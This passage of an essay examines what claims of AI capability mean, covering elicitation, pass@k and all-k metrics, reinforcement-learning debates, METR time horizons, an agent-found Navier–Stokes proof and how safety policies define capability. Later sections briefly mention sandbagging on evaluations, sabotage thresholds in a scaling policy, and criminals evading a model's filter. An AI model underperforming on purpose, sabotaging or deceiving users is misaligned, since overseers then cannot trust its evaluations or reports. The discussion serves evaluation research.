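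information absorbed = (total surprise at the training answers) − (number of training answers × average surprise at new answers after training)

A model that already has an ability should need to absorb little information from training to show it, while one that has to learn it should need more. To measure how much a model absorbs, testers record its surprise at each training answer just before it learns from that answer. Suppose its surprise at four answers is 6, 3, 1 and 1 bits, a total of 11. If its average surprise at new answers after training is 1 bit, four answers would total 4 bits, so it has absorbed 11 − 4 = 7 bits.

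The amount is often small. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses a related measure, the length of the shortest program that gets good results on a task. When programs could build on a pretrained model, a few kilobytes were enough for strong performance at mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions.

But a small amount of information can also create an ability. The ten-digit combination of Maisy's safe contains only about 33 bits. If someone tells her the number, she can open the safe, but nobody would say this only revealed an ability she already had. A kilobyte can store the answers to about 8,000 yes-or-no questions, and Donoway and colleagues point out that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about an underlying rule. Conversely, a model that already has an ability might need a lot of training to undo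 a well-made lock on it.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) instead counts training as elicitation if it makes a behaviour more likely that the model could already produce with a realistic budget of attempts and computation. Training creates a capability if it lets the model produce new behaviours within such a budget. Without that limit, almost nothing would count as new, because the model could already produce any text to which it gave even a tiny probability.

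Their argument also explains why a big improvement in scores is weak evidence of a new capability. In a common kind of training, the model earns rewards for good answers and pays a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result for a right and a wrong answer is:

new odds of the right answer = old odds × exp((reward for right − reward for wrong) ÷ β)

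Suppose a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If the rewards differ by 1 and β is 0.1, the odds of the right answer rise by a factor of about 22,000. The model now gives the right answer about 96 percent of the time, although it could already produce that answer before.

Whether the system could reach that answer depends on its budget of attempts, because ten would probably not produce it and 10,000 almost certainly would. Li and Liu accept that their distinction between revealing and teaching is relative to this budget. The boundary between the two is therefore not sharp, but a claim of ability is incomplete anyway unless it states the circumstances.

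None of these criteria is enough alone. The evidence that a treatment reveals an ability is strongest when the treatment adds little information, the improvement extends to questions unlike those in the treatment, and the same treatment fails on a similar model without the ability. Park and colleagues could make the last comparison using versions of their networks from before 6,000 steps.

### Why "cannot" is harder to establish

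If "can" means that a system succeeds reliably under at least one admissible set of conditions, then finding one such set is enough to show that it can do a task. Showing that it cannot requires ruling out reliable success under every admissible set. Repeating a failed test under the same conditions is not enough, because the other sets remain untested.

In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked three chatbots, GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for stories and practical advice. None of the 300 replies resolved a problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or something similar. By the usual statistical method, the true rate for such requests could be anything up to about 1.2 percent. Yet when Shigemura asked for examples of such solutions, the chatbots supplied them in 80 to 87 percent of trials. The 1.2 percent limit therefore applied only to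 the original kind of request.

The study is weak evidence of a hidden ability. Shigemura judged all the replies alone, and listing supernatural solutions is a different task from writing a story that contains one. Nobody had asked the chatbots for supernatural endings, so they hadn't failed at anything, and the result is mainly about what they tend to write.

Critics may worry that all these allowances make claims of ability impossible to refute. If a model fails, its defenders can blame the prompt, and if it fails with a better prompt, they can blame the time limit. Grzankowski and colleagues set out the critics' usual argument in three steps:

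1. If a model has an ability, it should do well at every kind of task for which that ability is sufficient.
2. The model fails at one of those tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability.

A system's failure can be a good argument that it lacks an ability, but only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with its having the ability. People often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah, and nobody concludes from this that they can't understand questions.

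The critics are right that an excuse shouldn't be accepted without evidence. Someone who blames the test format is predicting that the model will do better in another format, and testers can check this. If it does no better, the excuse fails, as the one about the chimpanzee's vocal tract did. Testers should also decide in advance which conditions are admissible, so that nobody can add a new one after every failure. If a model's defenders need a different excuse for each of ten failures, the simpler explanation is that the model lacks the ability.

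Failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the testers' methods for bringing out that ability have worked before. Suppose the methods succeed with 90 percent of models that have the ability and never with models that lack it. If we start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a new model has the ability, its failure should lower that to about 9 percent. Failure with a second set of methods will lower it much further only if those methods don't tend to fail on the same models as the first.

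Sometimes the way a system works shows that it can't do something. A product with no access to current information can't look up today's exchange rate, however the user words the request. In other cases, testers can make a narrower claim, for example that beginners can't get a model to do something within a day if they can change only the prompt. This claim still covers more prompts than anyone could try, but it doesn't cover further training or interventions on the model's internals.

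Millière and Rathkopf think that looking inside a network is the most direct way to find out whether something separate from the ability is causing its failures. But a mechanism that seems suited to the task may contribute little to what the network does, so finding one doesn't prove that the network can do the task.

Firestone's best example of a real inability comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but they did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. The task format can't easily explain this failure, because the networks succeeded at other tasks in the same format. Kim and colleagues also ruled out poor image resolution as the cause. They concluded that networks of this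 general type have a "fundamental inability" to learn visual relations efficiently and robustly. The experiment is good evidence that those nine networks couldn't make the judgment after that training, but a claim about every network of the type would also have to hold for larger networks and other training methods.

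## When a system succeeds only in some attempts

Because a language model picks its words partly at random, it may fail at a problem, succeed when someone asks again, and fail the third time. One lucky throw proves little about a dart player's ability. On Jaster's view, a subject has an ability only if it succeeds often enough, and what counts as enough depends on the conversation in which the ability is discussed. People who test AI systems have to choose how often a system must succeed, and two common measures are at opposite extremes.

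### At least one success, or nothing but successes

The first measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second is the probability that all k succeed. Researchers write it as pass^k, but "all-k" is harder to confuse with the other. If each attempt at a problem has the same probability p of success, independently of the rest, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

all-k = p^k

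Suppose a model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts. The probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. Suppose another model succeeds in 95 percent of attempts. The probability of 50 successes in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. So a model that nearly always fails can score far higher than one that nearly always succeeds if they are scored on these different measures. To have a 95 percent chance of 50 successes in a row, a model would have to succeed in about 99.9 percent of attempts.

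Testers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the successes c, and work out what would happen if they picked k of those attempts at random. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimates are:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

estimated all-k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

*AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. There are 45 ways to choose eight trials from the ten, and only one contains nothing but successes, so the estimated chance that eight attempts all succeed (all-8) is 2.2 percent. Every choice contains at least one success, so the estimated chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 100 percent. *AgentWorld* takes the lower figure to be the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience, but ten trials are too few to show that. If the agent's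 true success rate is 80 percent, the chance is 0.8^8, or about 17 percent. The estimates are right on average over many such tests, but any one may be far off.

Two models with the same average score can also differ in how consistently they solve each problem. Suppose both get 50 percent on a test, but one always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, while the other has an even chance of solving each problem on every attempt. With ten attempts per problem, the first model scores 50 percent on both pass@10 (solved at least once) and all-10 (solved every time). The second scores 99.9 percent on pass@10 and 0.1 percent on all-10.

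Guessing also raises pass@k scores. Someone who guesses at random on questions with four options has a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.75^10) of getting a given question right at least once in ten attempts. A model that scored 96 percent on pass@10 on the same questions would have done barely better than guessing. The score means little unless testers also report what a guesser would get with the same number of attempts. All-k has the opposite bias. A guesser gets all ten attempts at a question right only about once in a million tries, but a model with real skill may also score close to zero.

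### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The choice of measure matters most in a dispute that began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Many people believed that models learn new ways of reasoning through reinforcement learning, or training by rewards for good answers, on problems whose answers a computer can check. Yue and colleagues compared models trained this way with their base models, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

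The trained models did much better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had many attempts. The table gives the percentage of competition problems that one small model solved before and after training.

| Problems | 1 attempt, before | 1 attempt, after | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 9.9 | 42.5 | 67.2 | 64.3 |
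| New to the model | 10.2 | 28.3 | 69.1 | 63.9 |

Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it has a 90 percent chance on each of 70 problems and no chance on the other 30. Its score with one attempt at each problem rises from 2 to 63 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve about 99 percent of them, while the trained model could solve at most 70 percent.

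Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the base model's existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. On one 30-problem contest, the trained model solved 19 problems, all of which were among the 23 that the base model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. The base model also gave high probabilities to the solutions that the trained model wrote. By contrast, when researchers trained a model on solutions written by a stronger one, it did better than the base model at every number of attempts. This comparison shows that pass@k can detect a new ability.

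The claim that base models consistently do better when given many attempts is a little too strong. On one set of 500 problems, the versions trained by six different methods all beat the base model by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, even with 256 attempts. It is safer to conclude that training improved results a lot with one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts it improved them only a little or made them slightly worse.

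### Right answers and right reasoning

Guessing could explain some of the base models' success. Every answer in the 30-problem contest is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have about a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the written reasoning and the answer are correct. Another language model checked each solution several times, which removed flawed solutions that had raised the ordinary pass@k scores. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning. It states that its theory covers only the problems used in training and doesn't guarantee the same result on others.

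Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that the base model might be guessing, and read some of its solutions. Of the 25 hardest school-level problems it solved, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. But on the harder contest they could check only a handful of problems, and one correct solution among hundreds of attempts is still a low standard.

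*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) changes the standard instead. Its measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems for which at least a proportion τ of the attempts are correct. If τ is 1, every attempt must succeed, and if τ is tiny, one success in a great many attempts is enough. In the invented example, at a τ of 50 percent the base model covers practically none of the problems and the trained model covers 70 percent. At a τ of 1 percent, the base model covers most of them, again more than the trained model. Cover@τ is close to Jaster's view, applied to one problem at a time and with an explicit threshold. In the paper, several training methods ranked differently by Cover@τ than by success at the first attempt.

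By 2026 the replies included the more direct claim that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base version. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues this for training that follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. The claim is compatible with the findings of Yue and colleagues, who limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and expected that longer training, or training in which a model acts over many steps, might do better. Their largest model had 32 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading closed models without access to the base versions.

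Much of the disagreement disappears once we fix the number of attempts. The result of Li and Liu's test for whether training creates a capability depends on how many attempts are allowed. The training added little for someone who can try 256 times and recognise a correct solution, but if they will ask only once and use the answer, the model can now solve many problems that it could hardly solve before. The remaining factual question is whether longer or better training produces solutions that the base model would practically never reach, and the answer may differ between methods.

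### Task length at 50 and 80 percent

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes the success rate in its measure of ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50 percent time horizon", the length of task at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it, not the time the agent takes. To find the horizon, METR gives an agent many tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its success rate and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon.

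A model's 50 percent horizon can be much longer than its 80 percent horizon. For GPT-5, a model from August 2025, the 50 percent horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes and the 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Extending a curve of the same shape through those two points gives a 99 percent horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

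The shape of the curve is also open to doubt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. So a small change in the success rate could greatly change a horizon that falls between 2 and 30 minutes, as GPT-5's 80 percent horizon does.

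A 50 percent horizon of two hours means that an agent succeeds in about half its attempts at two-hour tasks. It could have an even chance on each task, or always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. METR says the actual pattern is between these two. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Retrying would therefore have helped with only about a third of the tasks, and could have raised its score to about two thirds, however many attempts it had. If every attempt had to succeed, its score would fall to about one third.

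Horizons have grown quickly since then. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) then reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A manager who hands over a week-long task still needs to check the result, because the 80 percent horizon is always shorter than the 50 percent horizon, and even the 80 percent horizon allows one failure in five.

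### Agents that do the same task again

Other researchers measure consistency by repeating each task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis in several stages, gave some of them three attempts at every task. On one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 26 (54 percent), but it succeeded all three times on only 15 (31 percent). It failed every attempt at a different group of 18 tasks. Consistency also varied with the kind of task, and a model could be erratic on a group of tasks that another model handled consistently.

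*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats average success on a single run as an agent's capability and success on every run as its reliability. Jaster would regard these as one thing, since on the success view someone who rarely succeeds isn't able to do the task. The distinction is still convenient because it lets engineers say that an update made an agent more reliable on tasks it could already do some of the time.

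*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency in an agent's results, in the steps it takes and in what it costs to run. But an agent can be consistent without being able to do a task, since one that fails every time has perfectly consistent results. Repeating an identical task also reveals only the variation caused by the agent's random choices and by chance events around it. Jo and Wilson found that rewording a question can change a model's success rate a great deal, which 50 runs with the same wording wouldn't show.

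### Research tasks at OpenAI

Figures from real work look different again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the shares completed without human intervention were:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
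|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

The type of task mattered even more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25 percent when they wrote code for running finished models. So an agent's chance of success on a particular type of task can be far from 46 percent.

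OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement alone. The change could exaggerate progress, but it could also hide it, since the success rate may stay level if researchers give better agents harder tasks. A task also doesn't count as completed unaided when a person stepped in, even if the agent would have finished it alone.

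*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with estimates based on METR's horizons. At 80 percent success, the METR-based task lengths are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The gap is good evidence that a METR horizon is not the length of work an agent can take over in an office. It is weaker evidence that METR measured the wrong thing, partly because Naam's METR-based estimates are extrapolations from other scores. The tasks also differ. METR's are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, while a research task at a company may depend on things that only colleagues know. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so an agent may be able to do long tasks of one kind but not the other.

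### When one success is enough

These success rates matter little to someone who needs only one correct answer and can recognise it. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts, and a checker accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one. Someone who runs the model 50 times and keeps whatever the checker accepts will get a correct solution 92 percent of the time, and over 99 percent of the time with 100 attempts. The model's pass@50 is the success rate of this search with 50 attempts. The search, which consists of the model, the repeated attempts and the checker, is reliable even though a single attempt is not. By Jaster's standard, the search is able to solve the problem, but the single attempt isn't good evidence that the model can.

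Without the checker, the user has 50 solutions, typically with 47 or 48 wrong, and no way to choose between them. An imperfect checker may not help much. If it accepts every correct solution but also 5 percent of the wrong ones, only about half of the solutions it accepts will be correct. The checker has to be better when successes are rarer, because if the model is right once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 20, the share falls to 2 percent.

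Formal mathematics has an extremely good way to identify successful attempts, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Some other kinds of work have no comparable check. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a model produced a good design once in 1,000 attempts, someone might have to read all 1,000 to find it.

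### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The question was whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the motion starts smoothly. The proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, all running on an unreleased model, found the proof around 88 hours after the company launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

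One success is enough to show that something was able to resolve the problem. It is less obvious what that something was.

The team's success doesn't show that each agent was able to find the proof, even with a very low success rate, because the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. If 10,000 agents had worked separately, each with a 0.03 percent chance of finding the proof, at least one would have found it about 95 percent of the time. But we can't calculate one agent's chances from the success of agents who worked together. Perhaps one agent could have found the proof alone, given enough time, but it is equally possible that none of them had any chance. We also can't calculate pass@10,000 from this case, because there weren't 10,000 independent attempts.

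The team of agents is a better candidate, but OpenAI's staff helped it. The staff chose the problems and gave groups of agents different versions of the question, asking some to prove that the equations never break down and others to prove that they can. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new result. Later the staff used a coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had received this guidance. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

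The staff may have had outside help too. They began after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and knowing that a problem can now be solved gives people more reason to persist. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released. If the agents had known the method, they would still have had to find the proof, but their success would be evidence of a narrower ability.

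Lean played a different role from the checker in the 50-attempt example. In OpenAI's account, Lean formally verified the solution only after the agents had reached it, so it didn't pick the solution out from thousands of failures. The agents and staff had to judge for themselves which ideas were worth pursuing, and Lean's check let us be sure afterwards that they had succeeded.

So the claim should be about the whole search, which involved many agents running on that model and communicating with each other, people directing them, and a very large budget. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes alone. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems together would cost $15 million at the public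 prices for GPT-6 Astra, which makes the share for Navier–Stokes about $6.5 million. People with access to the same model but only a few hundred dollars may well be unable to do anything similar.

With so many groups working, a mistake by one agent probably wouldn't have ruined the search. But one proof doesn't show that such a search can generally solve problems of this kind. The agents also tried the other open Millennium problems and a few more, and solved the one about fluids without viscosity. We can't fairly count the rest as failures, because staff moved agents off the other Millennium problems within days. To estimate a success rate, OpenAI would have to give every problem the same budget and report every result.

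## Which notion suits which claim

Someone who asks whether OpenAI's agents can solve problems like Navier–Stokes may be worried about a danger, deciding whether to use a product, or trying to predict what the agents will do next. Theories of ability don't all give the same answer, and the best answer for one purpose may be wrong for another. An invented example with simple numbers makes the theories easier to compare.

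Suppose a network looks for security flaws in short programs, each of which has one flaw. It finds the flaw 30 percent of the time when people ask plainly, and 90 percent of the time when the prompt is carefully worded but gives away no answers. A company sells a chatbot built around the network, but a filter blocks every request of this kind, so the chatbot never finds a flaw.

The table applies each view to the claim that the network can find these flaws.

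| View | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional analysis | varies with the attempt | only the outcome of that attempt counts |
| Dispositions (Fara, Vihvelin) | yes | it succeeds in most suitable test cases, and the filter is only a mask |
| Options and two-way powers (Maier, Steward) | no, unless it is an agent | only agents have them |
| Possibility (Lewis, Kratzer) | yes | it succeeds in some accessible worlds with either prompt |
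| Clusters (Brown) | no | neither prompt guarantees success |
| Act conditional analysis (Mandelkern and colleagues) | yes, if ordinary users can find the good prompt | enough people could get it to succeed |
| No obstacle (Lewis's notes) | yes, if writing text is a basic action | nothing robustly prevents the right answer |
| Dependence (Santorio) | neither true nor false | luck settles whether it succeeds |
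| Success rate (Jaster), counting requests instead of intentions | yes with the good prompt, perhaps not with the plain one | 90 percent is probably often enough, 30 percent may not be |
| Conditional account for models (Harding and Sharadin) | yes, if its answers are directed at the task | it is reliable under one set of conditions |
| Disposition measured against difficulty (Voudouris and colleagues) | no verdict yet | two averages don't show how difficulty affects success |

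Much of the disagreement is about whether the good prompt counts when most people don't use it, and how much a system can fail and still have the ability. The views differ little on the chatbot. If the filter is part of the chatbot and never fails, the chatbot can't find flaws for its users.

### Ruling out a danger

A government may want to know whether criminals could use the network to break into computers. The plain-prompt figure of 30 percent is too low, because criminals have a reason to look for better prompts. The chatbot's figure of zero is also misleading if they could get around the filter or steal the network. The government needs to know what the network can do under the best elicitation criminals could achieve. If the claim weren't limited to what they could achieve, it would be trivial, because almost any network could learn the task with enough further training.

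The success rate needn't be high, because a criminal can test whether a supposed flaw is real. If attempts are independent, a criminal who made ten plain requests about the same program would find its flaw at least once about 97 percent of the time. If a less perfect filter let through one request in 100, sending 1,000 plain requests would produce about three correct answers.

Voudouris and colleagues object to relying on elicitation. Testers try only a few situations, chosen to provoke bad behaviour, so they learn little about what a system would do elsewhere. They also can't ethically run tests for the worst dangers, so claims about what a system can do under the best elicitation may be hardest to test for those dangers.

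This is a strong objection to using elicitation as the only evidence, but the government's question is still the right one. Researchers who extrapolate from harmless tasks instead still have to predict what a determined user could achieve, so they should use the good prompt in those tasks too.

### Relying on a product

A software company that wants to check its own programs needs to know how often a product will succeed when its staff use it on those programs. If the company runs the network without the filter and its staff ask plainly, that rate is about 30 percent. The 90 percent figure matters only if someone teaches the staff the good prompt or builds it into the product. The rate the company needs is close to Jaster's success rate, limited to the situations in which the company will use the product.

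Results from other settings can be a poor guide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes an agent that wrote working code, though people still had to do a lot of work to fix its documentation, formatting and quality. Another study it cites, from 2025, found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on complex coding tasks when they used AI, although they believed it was making them more productive. Current tools are much better, so that figure is out of date, but the result is still a good reason to measure the people and the tool together.

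The actual setting may be temporary, since the staff may find a better prompt within a week. A buyer who looked only at the 30 percent would reject a product that an hour's work could make excellent, so there is good reason to look at both figures before buying. Once the company relies on the answers, though, the number of flaws it misses depends on how its staff actually use the product. It should also find out which flaws the product misses, because if they are mostly of one kind, an attacker can look for that kind.

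### Explaining and predicting failures

An engineer may want to know why the network missed a flaw, or how well it will do on longer programs. The most useful notion here is a disposition measured against difficulty, because the engineer can't learn these things from either average. Suppose that, with the good prompt, the network succeeds on 99 percent of programs under 100 lines and 54 percent of longer ones. A customer with only long programs should expect a success rate of about 54 percent, whatever the average is.

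The measurements can help separate possible causes of the network's failures, even if the engineer doesn't know what happens inside it. If success falls as programs get longer but stays level as they get more variables, the engineer has evidence that the failures are related to length rather than to the number of variables. A sceptic may still object that saying the network fails on long programs because it is disposed to fail on them explains no more than the doctor in Molière's play, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

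The lack of a good theory of difficulty is a more serious problem. Voudouris and colleagues accept that we don't yet know which features of mathematical problems make them hard for language models. If testers measure the wrong feature, the resulting curve may predict badly. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that tests need only predict outcomes such as failures in use, even if the scores don't correspond to an identifiable ability. They accept that prediction matters, but reply that unclear scores can hide how a system fails. Zhou and colleagues' results give this reply some support, since predictions based on a question's demands held up better on unfamiliar benchmarks than predictions from rival methods.

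### Comparing systems or people

Suppose a second network finds 50 percent of the flaws with the plain prompt and 60 percent with the best prompt anyone has found for it. To find out which network is better at finding flaws, we should give each its best prompt, as Harding and Sharadin suggest. The first network then does better, finding 90 percent of the flaws to the second's 60. When we compare networks with people, we should likewise give each side a version of the test that suits it.

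This standard can lead someone to choose the wrong system for a job, besides rewarding whoever searches hardest for a good prompt. An employer whose staff will always ask plainly should choose the second network, even though the first is more able under its best conditions. The employer needs a product to rely on, so both networks should be tested on the plain requests the staff will make.

### How official texts use the word

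In its glossary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". This suggests success in a stated setting, although the definition relies on the word "can" and doesn't specify a success rate. But the glossary also defines sandbagging as performing "below its capabilities" on evaluations. In that definition, a capability is something a system could show under better conditions, even if it doesn't do so in the test.

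The report also uses "cannot" in two ways. Its list of things that most experts agree general-purpose AI cannot do includes writing text without false statements "with very high reliability", so a system that often manages this could still belong on the list. When the report discusses why it is hard to prove that a system cannot do something dangerous, "cannot" means that no prompt would work. The list also includes independently carrying out projects that take several days. METR's 50 percent horizon has since reached about a working week, so that entry is out of date for self-contained software tasks if succeeding half the time is enough. It may still be true if "can" requires success 99 times out of 100.

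The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, describes elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities and other features, so that testers can measure the full range that "can likely be attained". This is the best-conditions notion, though "enhance" could mean creating an ability as well as revealing one.

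Developers who sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their elicitation must match what relevant "misuse actors" could achieve, and it must also match the "expected use context", including similar tools. For the invented network, matching misuse actors points to 90 percent, while matching the expected use context might point to 30 percent or to zero. Both figures belong in a risk assessment, and a single figure for "the model's capability" can't meet both requirements.

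Elsewhere, the code warns that refusals may lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates", which implies that a model keeps a capability it refuses to use. It also classes a lack of "performance reliability" as a propensity. This is odd, since an archer who usually misses isn't inclined to miss but, on Jaster's view, has less of the ability to hit the target.

The code's rule for comparing models could allow less testing of a model that is more capable. A developer may do less testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible differences. Suppose the earlier model finds 35 percent of the flaws with the plain prompt and 40 percent with its best one. The invented network would look slightly less capable on a plain-prompt benchmark, even though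 it finds 90 percent with the good prompt. The code also requires that there be no known difference in capabilities that could materially increase the risk, but this helps only if someone has already found the good prompt.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' practices with these requirements. It lists reporting pass@5 results as one example of adjusting a model's computation. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, the invented network would score 83 percent on pass@5 with the plain prompt.

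Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, uses several notions in one table of thresholds:

- For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training. This is a claim about what people can do with the system.
- For new kinds of weapons, it is what a well-resourced team "could, using the model, accomplish" that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. This is also about people, but it is closer to possibility under the best elicitation.
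- For sabotage, it is what systems could plausibly do "if directed toward this goal". This is close to the conditional analysis, with being directed in place of trying.
- For automated AI research, one test is whether models could "fully substitute" for all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This requires reliable success in a real workplace. The other test is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which is an effect of using the models and not a capability of any one of them.

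Anthropic separates ability from propensity when it lists evidence against sabotage. A developer may argue that its models "lack the ability" to carry out irreversible sabotage or "lack the propensity" to deceive or sabotage users. The mixture of thresholds may be sensible because the dangers differ, but a single test score couldn't show whether a model had crossed all of them. When Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, it said that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering.

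OpenAI's usage is more uniform. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's *Preparedness Framework*. It said that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This describes what Astra can do under favourable conditions and gives no success rate. It is consistent with a passage in the framework, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, under which the result of any single round of elicitation is a lower bound. The framework's wording may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it.

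### Is one notion basic?

Voudouris and colleagues' view suggests a way to reduce these notions to one. Suppose we knew a system's probability of success in every possible condition, including every prompt, tool and level of difficulty. We could then calculate the figures that the government and the software company need:

best result a user could get = the highest success rate among the conditions that the user could bring about

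success rate in use = the sum, over all conditions, of (share of requests made in that condition × success rate in that condition)

If 80 percent of a company's requests use the plain prompt and 20 percent use the good one, the second formula gives 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90, or 42 percent. The first gives 90 percent for any user who could find the good prompt. A comparison of systems would use the best result for each.

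This is the best case for treating the disposition as basic, but besides facts about the system, the calculation requires someone to specify which users matter, what they could find out, and which requests they will send. The success rates also don't show whether a system succeeded by memorising answers, or what resources each success took.

Jo and Wilson argue for keeping several theories of capability, partly because different theories can give different results for the same answers. In their experiment, one small model was equally accurate on a task about word categories and a task about sarcasm. Its ability score under item response theory was higher on the first, because those questions were harder. Another of their theories includes the time a person needs to answer. An AI system's response time depends heavily on its hardware, so they propose measuring computation instead for systems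 that adjust how long they reason. Two networks that both find 90 percent of the flaws would then differ in measured capability if one needed 100 times as much computation.

These positions are closer than they look. The full pattern of success may explain why most capability claims are true, as Charley's training explains why he can play the piano, but we would still need the other notions to say which part of the pattern a claim is about. Kratzer's rule unifies the claims in a different way, by giving "can" one meaning and letting the conversation determine which facts are relevant. The rule is compatible with either position because it concerns the meaning of "can", not what makes a network succeed.

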